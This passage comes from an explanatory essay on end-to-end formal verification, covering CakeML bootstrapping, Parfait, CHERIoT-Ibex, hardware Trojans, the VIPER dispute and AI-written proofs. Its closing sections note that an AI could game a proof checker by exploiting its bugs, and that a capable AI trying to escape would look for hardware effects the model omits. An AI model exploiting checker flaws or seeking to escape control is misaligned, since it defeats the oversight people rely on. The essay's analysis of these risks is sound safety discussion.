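Compiling the compiler's clean source with the infected binary produces another infected binary. A proof about the source does not help, because the malicious code is only in the binary. CompCert is exposed to this attack because users build it with the OCaml compiler, which could be infected.

CakeML's developers avoid the problem by running their compiler inside the logic. The compiler is a function in HOL, so the proof assistant can evaluate it on the compiler's own source, one inference at a time. This produces a list of bytes and a theorem that these bytes implement the compiler function. CakeML's documentation calls this "proof-grounded bootstrapping". No existing compiler binary translates the source, so an infected one cannot copy itself into the result. If the bytes contained Thompson's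 changes, the theorem would be false, because the compiled login program would accept a password that its source rejects.

This leaves a smaller opening for the attack. HOL is itself a compiled program, so an infected compiler could make it accept a false theorem or write out bytes that differ from those in the theorem. The attacker would have to anticipate the proof assistant and corrupt it without disturbing any other proof. People can also repeat the evaluation with a copy of HOL built with a different compiler. The same attack could work one level down, where a synthesis tool that recognised Silver could add a back door to the circuit while the theorem about the Verilog remained true.

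### A lightbulb and a server

Silver's designers invented its instruction set, and wc reads text that is already in memory when the program starts. Erbsen and colleagues criticise simplifications of this kind in earlier stacks. Their 2021 system controls a lightbulb over a network and uses the standard RISC-V instruction set. A single Coq proof covers the application, device drivers, compiler and processor. The software is written in Bedrock2, a simple language resembling C. The processor has a four-stage pipeline and is written in Kami, a framework for designing hardware inside Coq.

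The two halves of the project originally had separate descriptions of RISC-V, one convenient for hardware and one for software, and the researchers had to prove that the two match before they could join their theorems. The combined theorem covers functional correctness but not timing. The proof ends at the Kami description, so users have to trust the tools that translate it into Verilog. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes the theorem as covering "everything digital", and presents Kôika, the successor to Kami, as a framework in which developers can also prove protection from timing attacks.

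A joint proof cannot show that its version of RISC-V is the one other people use. A compiler and a processor that shared the same misunderstanding of RISC-V would still work together. The team therefore tested each half with a mainstream counterpart, and *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, 2020) reports that both the verified software and the verified hardware worked. Nobody can test Silver this way, because no other processor uses its instruction set.

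Three years after the lightbulb proof, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues verified a server that changes one bit of state when it receives a correctly signed network message (*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, 2024). The top-level specification consists of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves, so the proof again assumes a correct processor. But the software is much harder to verify than the lightbulb's, and the theorem also bounds the server's memory use.

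Similar proofs can cover instructions that firmware emulates. In one Coq example, a RISC-V processor has no multiplication circuit, so software computes the product whenever a program executes a multiply instruction. The theorem is that programs behave as though the hardware had the instruction. A proof of this kind would have failed for the firmware that wrote −1 instead of 0 on the BeagleV Fire.

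### Proving that a circuit reveals nothing extra

None of these stacks has a theorem about secrets. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, prove one for hardware security modules (HSMs), small devices that keep cryptographic keys and use them on request. Their framework, Parfait, covers everything from a short specification down to the circuit. One of their modules, which signs certificates, has a specification of about 40 lines and an implementation of 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog.

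The attacker in their theorem controls the computer that the module is plugged into. They can set every input wire and read every output wire in every clock cycle. The definition of security compares two situations:

- In the real one, the wires lead to the module.
- In the ideal one, they lead to an emulator, which can ask the specification for signatures but never sees the key.

If the attacker can't tell the difference, they learn nothing from the wires beyond what the signatures reveal. Suppose the module took one cycle longer to sign when a certain bit of the key was 1. The emulator doesn't have access to that bit, so it could not always produce its output in the right cycle, and the proof would fail. In practice, the emulator runs a second copy of the circuit with dummy data and inserts the specification's output when the copy finishes its calculation. The proof of the Granite core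 uses its shadow core in much the same way.

Knox, the team's earlier framework, compared the circuit with the specification directly. This worked only for simpler modules, because an SMT solver can't bridge the gap between the mathematics of public-key signatures and optimised code running on a pipelined processor. Parfait adds three levels in between. If ≈ stands for the relation between the real and ideal situations, then

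> circuit ≈ assembly ≈ C ≈ Low\* ≈ specification

where Low\* is a language like C inside the verification tool F\*. Athalye and colleagues proved in Coq that the relation is transitive, so the circuit also stands in this relation to the specification.

The hardest step is proving that the circuit matches the assembly, because one signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles. Parfait runs both with symbols instead of numbers, and by the end of a signature the formulas would be far too complicated for a solver to compare. Parfait therefore runs the two side by side and pauses frequently. At each pause, the solver proves that a register holds the same value in both, and Parfait replaces the two formulas for that value with a single new symbol. The check took 80 hours for the signing module on the Ibex processor, but only six minutes for a module that hashes passwords.

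This check covers one program on one circuit, so nobody has to prove that the processor is correct for all programs. That let the researchers use Ibex and PicoRV32, two existing open-source processors, with small changes. After finishing Ibex, they needed two hours and ten new lines of proof to switch to PicoRV32. The check also exposes timing leaks that a compiler introduces, so ordinary CompCert is good enough, even though nobody has proved that it keeps constant-time code constant-time.

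It also covers CompCert's unproved last stage. The assembly in the proof is the compiler's output before that stage, while the circuit's memory holds the final binary, so a mistake in the expansion, the printing or GCC's assembler would cause a mismatch between them.

The connections between the stages are weaker than in the CakeML and Coq stacks, because several are made only on paper, where no proof assistant checks them. For example, the compiler from Low\* to C and CompCert each have their own definition of what C means, and Athalye and colleagues assume that the two agree for these programs. Users also have to trust the SMT solver, the translation of the circuit into the form the tool analyses, and about 100 lines of code that describe how a correctly behaving computer communicates with the module. The theorem does not cover power consumption, temperature or electromagnetic radiation.

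### Checking an existing processor

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) verified only one layer, the processor, but did so for all programs. CHERIoT-Ibex is Microsoft's extension of Ibex for small embedded devices, and lowRISC uses it on a development board. It implements a form of CHERI, in which the hardware turns every pointer into a capability by attaching a range of addresses and a set of permissions. A program can make a new capability only from an old one, and only by shrinking the range or removing permissions. CHERI's protection depends on this rule, which is called monotonicity.

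The official specification is in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Ploix and colleagues built a prototype tool that translates Sail into SystemVerilog, an extended form of Verilog, and used Jasper, a commercial verification tool from Cadence, to compare the result with the processor. They showed that, for runs of any length, the processor sends memory the same sequence of reads and writes as the specification. The main method was k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first k clock cycles and that whenever it holds for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

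They found about 30 bugs, and four of these broke monotonicity. One was in the check that a memory access stays within its range. For an access of w bytes at address a, the processor compared a with t − w, where t marks the top of the range. If t is 0 and w is 4, then

> t − w = 0 − 4, which wraps around to 2³² − 4

and a program could reach memory outside its range. The buffer overflow in Lean's runtime also came from a calculation that wrapped around.

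Two other bugs came from the way the processor saves space. It stores only some of the digits of each bound and takes the rest from the pointer's current address. A simplified decimal version stores the last two digits:

| Address | Stored digits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,234 | 20 and 60 | 1,220 to 1,260 |
| 1,534 | 20 and 60 | 1,520 to 1,560 |

Changing a capability's address can also change its range, so the processor has to detect this and invalidate the capability. The designers left out this check for interrupts because they believed an earlier stage had already dealt with addresses outside the range. But a program could jump to such an address, and if an interrupt arrived before memory responded, the processor saved a capability with a different range. To expose this, a random test would have to produce the jump, a slow memory response and the interrupt in the right order. The designers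 confirmed the bugs and had fixed many of them by the time of the paper.

The result has several limits. Ploix and colleagues worked from a modified copy of the Sail specification, and they acknowledge that their theorem is about this copy. They assumed that memory answers within ten cycles, and excluded debugging and memory bus errors. They did not prove the multiplication and division instructions correct, though they expect that symbolic techniques for arithmetic could. The last step, from Jasper's results to the statement about all runs, is an argument on paper. Users also have to trust Jasper and the translation from Sail.

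The theorem also does not cover timing. A separate project, VeriCHERI, found that an attacker could in principle use timing to learn a little about any word in CHERIoT-Ibex's memory, in a way that resembles Meltdown.

### One person and a group of AI agents

Most of these projects took teams of specialists. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a stack that one person built by directing Claude agents on consumer subscriptions. It includes a compiler, a small multitasking system and a chip with a RISC-V core. The stack took seven days of a five-week project that was mostly about mathematics. Hickey submitted the first version of the chip design to a shared manufacturing run on 10 August and revised it before the run closed. The chips are due in May 2027.

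Hickey read the theorem statements, but no person reviewed the proofs or wrote any of the RTL. For each specification, the agents also produced a simpler restatement, and Lean checked that the original implies it. Everything in the restatement is therefore proved, though it may omit part of the original.

The chain on the hardware side has four links, and Lean checks only one of them:

| Link | What it establishes | Checker |
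|---|---|---|
| 1 | The design files that the agents' Lean code generates meet their specification | Lean's kernel |
| 2 | The Verilog that the chip tools read matches those files | SAT-based equivalence check |
| 3 | A comparison that Hickey calls the synthesis miter | the miter |
| 4 | The netlist matches the Verilog | SAT-based equivalence check |

A SAT solver is like an SMT solver but handles only true and false values. To compare two circuits A and B, it searches for an input x with A(x) ≠ B(x), using a miter, a circuit that feeds the same input to both designs and signals any difference. If no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. This result covers every input, but it comes from the solver and the open-source tool Yosys, and Lean does not check a proof of it. Hickey explains that Lean could not check these links because nobody had published a general tool for importing Verilog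 into it.

Only part of the chip goes through the first link. In the submission of 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), or 31.9%, came from artifacts that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from RTL that the agents wrote directly. Hickey gives no such percentage for the revised design. Its generated parts are three units that multiply and add numbers and the circuits that pass data to and from them. The agents wrote the RISC-V core directly. Even the generated parts are guaranteed to be correct on the chip only if links 2 to 4 also hold.

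So no single theorem like CakeML's covers the whole stack, and Lean has not confirmed that a program runs correctly on the whole circuit. The stack is significant mostly because Hickey, working alone, produced verified software and a chip design with a partly verified circuit in only a week. Hickey is an expert who once built a proof assistant, and does not claim that other people could match this pace. Hickey also withdrew a measurement of how much verification adds to the cost, because repeating it changed the result by a factor of 52.

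### How these processors compare with commercial ones

| Processor | Where it appears | Design |
|---|---|---|
| VAMP | Verisoft | pipelined, out of order |
| Silver | CakeML | in order, no pipeline |
| Kami processor | lightbulb | four-stage pipeline |
| Ibex | Parfait | two-stage pipeline |
| CHERIoT-Ibex | Sail comparison | three-stage pipeline; no branch predictor, cache or virtual memory |

Laptop and server processors have several cores, large caches and elaborate prediction, and they execute many instructions out of order. Compiling a one-line program takes two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor and about four hours on Silver, roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times as long, partly because Silver runs on an FPGA.

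The gap is much smaller for security modules, because commercial ones can also use simple processors. Parfait's module makes 1.1 signatures per second, while two commercial modules, the Nitrokey HSM 2 and the YubiHSM 2, make 12.5 and 13.7. Most of the difference seems to be due to the compiler. When Athalye and colleagues compiled the same software with GCC, Parfait's module made 8.1 signatures per second. The comparison with the commercial modules is rough, since the devices have different processors and clock speeds.

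Proofs have reached Ibex, a small processor used in real products, but larger processors remain difficult. Ploix and colleagues note that Arm's engineers checked much more complex processors with a similar method, but only for runs of limited length, and they left out exceptions and memory management. Athalye and colleagues say that Parfait would need new ideas to handle Intel's and AMD's out-of-order processors.

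These limits matter for seL4, whose proofs rely on virtual memory to keep programs apart. CHERIoT-Ibex has no virtual memory, so it could not run the kernel in the form the proofs describe. None of the stacks discussed here includes seL4.

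## Where does proof have to stop, and is going lower worth it?

The deepest of these proofs end at a circuit written in Verilog, and Hickey's solver checks go one layer further, to a netlist. A netlist is still only a written description, so engineers have to arrange its gates on a chip and make sure signals arrive in time, and then a factory has to make the chip.

### From RTL to silicon

Synthesis works much like compilation. The tool may replace "(a and b) or (a and c)", which needs three gates, with "a and (b or c)", which needs two. Engineers rarely prove the synthesis tool correct. Instead, they check its output with an equivalence checker like Hickey's, which performs translation validation for circuits. The example above has only eight possible inputs, so a checker can try them all. For a whole processor, the checker typically pairs up the registers in the two descriptions and compares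 the logic between them piece by piece. If every piece matches and both circuits start in the same state, they agree for all inputs and any number of clock cycles. Engineers still have to trust the checker, including its interpretation of Verilog.

The gates in a netlist are standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library for the factory's process. A layout tool decides where each cell goes and how the wires run. Another program then works out which circuit the drawn shapes form and compares it with the netlist. This comparison covers the whole drawing, but only if the library describes each cell correctly.

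Timing closure means adjusting the design until every signal arrives before the next clock tick. A timing tool adds up the worst-case delays along each path. Suppose a signal passes through three gates that take at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 nanoseconds, and the register at the end needs another 0.05:

> 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.95

This is fast enough for a clock that ticks once per nanosecond. The analysis covers every path, as a proof would, but its delays come from measurements and simulations of the factory's transistors. If the second gate actually takes 0.5 nanoseconds, the total is 1.05 and the register may store a wrong value. The equivalence checker can't detect this error because it doesn't model delays.

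| Step | Checked for all cases | Trusted or only tested | A change that would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | the netlist computes what the RTL computes | the checker | one made after the check |
| Layout | the drawing forms the netlist's circuit | the cell library | a cell swapped in the file on its way to the factory |
| Timing closure | every path is fast enough, given the delays | the delays | a transistor that the factory makes slower |
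| Fabrication | nothing | each chip on some inputs, a few chips under a microscope | a circuit that waits for a rare input |

### Hidden circuits

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes its two usual parts: a trigger, which often waits for a rare event, and a payload, which does the harm. Suppose the trigger is one particular value in a 64-bit register. A tester who tried a billion random values per second would need 585 years on average to hit it. The solver used in the equivalence check should find that value, because it considers all of them, but the check can't detect a circuit that the attacker adds afterwards.

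Software that searches netlists for suspicious structures is not yet a good substitute. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted imitation Trojans in industrial-scale netlists in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them.

Most companies that design chips send their layouts to outside factories. To check what comes back, inspectors can grind down a few chips, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. This destroys the chips, so it can't cover the ones that customers receive. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could fool even this inspection by swapping one standard cell for another from the same library. A single factory employee with access to the layout files could make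 such a swap.

The researchers used published images of four chips from successive manufacturing generations. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical connections between layers, and averaged many copies of each cell to reduce the effect of image noise. In all four libraries they found cells that do different things but look the same or nearly the same. Most were a function and its inverse, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they agree. The problem was worst in the library for the smallest transistors.

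Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to design a back door in Ibex that gives a program privileges it should not have. Parfait's proofs about programs on Ibex would still be true of the Verilog if a factory made this change. The researchers did not test whether electrical measurements would reveal the swaps. As an easy defence, they suggest that designers identify the look-alike cells in advance and tell the layout tools not to use them.

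This defence works only against attackers who swap cells. *CRESS* (2026) discusses an attack by Becker and colleagues that alters only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. The altered chip gives correct outputs but leaks an encryption key through its power consumption, so no test of its outputs could detect the change. *CRESS* describes the alteration as invisible to an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues cite techniques that make dopants visible, but expect them to be costly and difficult to use on a whole chip. They see no practical defence against a factory that can change anything.

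### Testing a model against a chip

The hardware model also needs checking. Tools can generate an emulator from an instruction-set description written in a language like Sail. Testers then run the same instructions on the emulator and on a real chip, and compare the resulting registers and memory. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *BP* that Fox and Myreen tested their model of the Arm instruction set extensively against several processors.

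One mismatch is enough to show that the model and the chip differ, but no practical number of matches can show that they always agree. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2¹²⁸ pairs, and testing a single addition instruction on all of them at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Random samples can miss a lot. The Pentium's division bug affected about one case in 9 billion, so the chance that a billion random divisions would all have come out right is

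> (1 − 1/9,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 90%

Testers improve their odds by choosing awkward values, but they still learn only about the instructions, chips and conditions they tried.

Models can also be wrong where there is no definite result to test. Arm's manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN", and these may change at any moment. One model derived from Fox and Myreen's represents them all with one fixed but unspecified value. Someone could therefore use it to prove that an instruction returns the same unknown result every time, which is false of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot think this did no harm to the isolation proofs researchers used the model for. Whether a model is accurate enough depends on the property someone wants to prove.

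An omission from seL4's own model hid a real leak. Within a month of the developers' warning about registers that the kernel fails to clear, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the platform they had verified. Arm processors record whether a program has reserved an address for an uninterrupted update, and the kernel did not clear this record when it switched programs. One program could have used it to signal to another. The team then proved confidentiality for Fox and Myreen's more detailed model, partly to make sure it contained no other such record.

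### Fetzer's argument and the VIPER dispute

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that problems like these are unavoidable. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a running program is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee how a physical process will behave. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, completely guarantee a program's performance.

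The reaction to Fetzer's article was hostile. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published it, accused him of misrepresenting the field, arguing that verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. *Computers and Mathematics*, a column on the debate, describes Fetzer's target more narrowly, as "a certain conception of program verification".

Some people were selling that conception. VIPER was a 32-bit processor that Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), part of the Ministry of Defence, had designed for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. Advertisements promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. Cohn, who did the main proofs at Cambridge, objected. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, sets out what she had and had not proved:

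| Description of VIPER | Relation to the more abstract descriptions |
|---|---|
| Top level: what each instruction does | none above it |
| Major-state level: each instruction as a series of events | proved to match the top level |
| Block level: registers and the logic between them | behaviour derived, but comparison with the top level unfinished |
| Gates | checked by RSRE with a special simulation method, without a formal proof |

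Even the finished proof had gaps. Both of its levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover what the unit calculated. The top level did not describe resets or what happens when memory fails to respond, so no proof against that level could cover them either.

Cohn makes Fetzer's point about devices and adds that intentions can't be verified either, since they exist only in the designers' minds. Both problems arose in practice. Cohn had to translate part of the block level from a diagram, accidentally swapped the names of two wires, and derived plausible results from the wrong circuit before noticing. She also found that the two upper descriptions contained errors that were not in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents.

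NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, the company behind the 1989 verified stack. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found too little evidence that the gates had been proved to match the top level. They also pointed out that nobody had shown that VIPER's addition, as specified, was addition of either signed or unsigned numbers, so a programmer could not use the specification to prove that a program adds two signed integers correctly.

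The dispute had commercial consequences. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* article about Teknis, an Australian company that was using VIPER to control railway signals and crossings and was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. The ministry called it a matter of "interpretation of the words". In May 1991 a minister told Parliament that VIPER was still the best processor available for safety-critical work and that nobody had found an error in its design, but declined to say more because of legal proceedings (Hansard, 1991). A later Hansard entry, *Charter Technologies liquidation*, shows that the company licensed to sell VIPER had gone into liquidation.

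MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, concluded that people disagreed fundamentally about what "proof" means. That explains part of the quarrel. RSRE considered its simulation method sound because it might reject a correct circuit but should never accept a wrong one, and someone could reasonably call that a proof. Cohn reserved the word for steps in an explicit logic. But the claim about the gates was unjustified in either sense, because nobody had finished comparing the block level with the top level.

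### What a proof does to doubt

In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, VIPER's project leader, Kershaw, conceded Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device. Murray and van Oorschot agree, and add that observations, such as a Rowhammer attack, cannot refute a sound proof.

The letter's reply to Fetzer, that nobody had promised certainty, describes most researchers fairly but not their audience. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words like "unhackable" or "bug free". Even experts need time to work out what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a week understanding seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

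A proof confines doubt to its assumptions. The seL4 Foundation argues that people deciding whether to trust the kernel can now examine a short list of assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. They can check those assumptions by inspecting the assembly code, testing the hardware model against chips, and measuring how often memory fails. Testing depends on assumptions too. Someone who relies on fuzzing assumes that the program in use will never reach a state the fuzzer missed, which is almost certainly false for a large program.

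I find this reply convincing for the assumptions that somebody has written down.

It is weaker for those hidden in the model. Nobody reading the list would have found the record Lyons discovered, because the model lacked it.

Proofs can also restrict how people use a system. seL4's confidentiality theorem assumes that device interrupts are off, so drivers have to poll their devices. A system builder who needs interrupts and cares only about keeping memory separate gets no guarantee from the theorem as it stands, although a version that covers this case may well be provable.

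### Where the next hour of work should go

People who build full stacks argue that joint proofs remove mistakes at the interfaces, such as the contradictory alignment assumption in CakeML's compiler theorem. *VIPER project*, a summary in NASA's archive, similarly reports that most of the VIPER developers' problems arose between different formalisms, such as the English description and the formal specification.

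Monniaux and Boulmé favour systematically testing the unproved parts over shrinking the logical core. They also doubt that generating machine code directly from a proof assistant is clearly safer than going through OCaml. The direct route requires trusting less code, but only a few projects use a specialised code generator, so its bugs are less likely to be noticed than those in the OCaml compiler, which many people use every day. CakeML, which takes the direct route, had trouble with the size of offsets on one processor family, much as CompCert did on PowerPC.

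A proof that extended down to the circuit would have exposed that kind of mistake, because a circuit has a fixed number of wires for an offset. But most compilers produce code for commercial processors whose circuits are secret, so testing is the only option.

Kershaw put almost as much effort into redundancy as into correctness. Two VIPER chips could run as a pair and stop if their results differed, which covers physical faults that a proof can't. But identical chips share their design errors, so comparing their results doesn't reveal them. A proof covers many of these errors, and RSRE also sponsored a second, independent gate-level design in a different technology to guard against faults in the design software and the manufacturing process.

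A simpler precaution is to keep important keys on a separate device that runs nobody else's code, since Spectre and Rowhammer usually require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. This does not help against a defective chip or a dishonest manufacturer.

For most verified software, the best next step is to test the code at the trust boundary, because testing takes little effort and most of the known bugs were there. A joint proof is worth more for a small device that rarely changes, such as a security module. Below the netlist, a second design from a different factory probably adds more assurance than any further theorem.

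### What cheaper proofs change

These judgements assume that proofs take a lot of work, but that is changing quickly. Anthropic compares its work on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, with the 20 person-years that seL4's verification took. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or nearly 1.5 million per library. Claude proved that test programs of the kind fuzzers run can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No fuzzer could have established this, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different inputs of 100 bytes. The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

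At this price, developers can afford to prove unglamorous code such as parsers and runtimes, where many of the bugs in verified systems have been. They may also be able to repair proofs after every change, so fewer go out of date the way Jasmin's did. Joint proofs should also take less work, as Hickey's week on one suggests.

The assumptions do not become easier to satisfy. Anthropic's proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, not the same libraries compiled for a laptop's x86 processor. The proofs also rely on the same model of the processor, so one hardware flaw can affect them all. On a chip with the GhostWrite flaw, another program could overwrite the memory of any of the 123 libraries.

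Generating proofs in large numbers with AI weakens Monniaux and Boulmé's argument that nobody is likely to exploit a bug in Coq by accident. One past bug let users prove a false statement by defining a data type with more than 255 cases. An AI system that tries millions of proofs until the checker accepts one might find such a bug without anybody intending it. Independent proof checkers are therefore more valuable than they were when people wrote every proof.

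Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed resting AI safety on proofs of this kind. Powerful AI systems would write software together with proofs that it meets human specifications, and secure hardware would refuse to run anything without such a proof. They argue that people would not have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. Critics such as Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, reply that the harms people fear most happen in the physical world, which nobody can model precisely enough to prove them impossible. The proposal is more plausible for narrow claims, such as that a chip runs only approved programs. Even then, someone has to make sure that the factory built the right chip, and a capable AI trying to escape would search for effects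 that the model of the chip omits, as the discoverers of Rowhammer and Spectre did.
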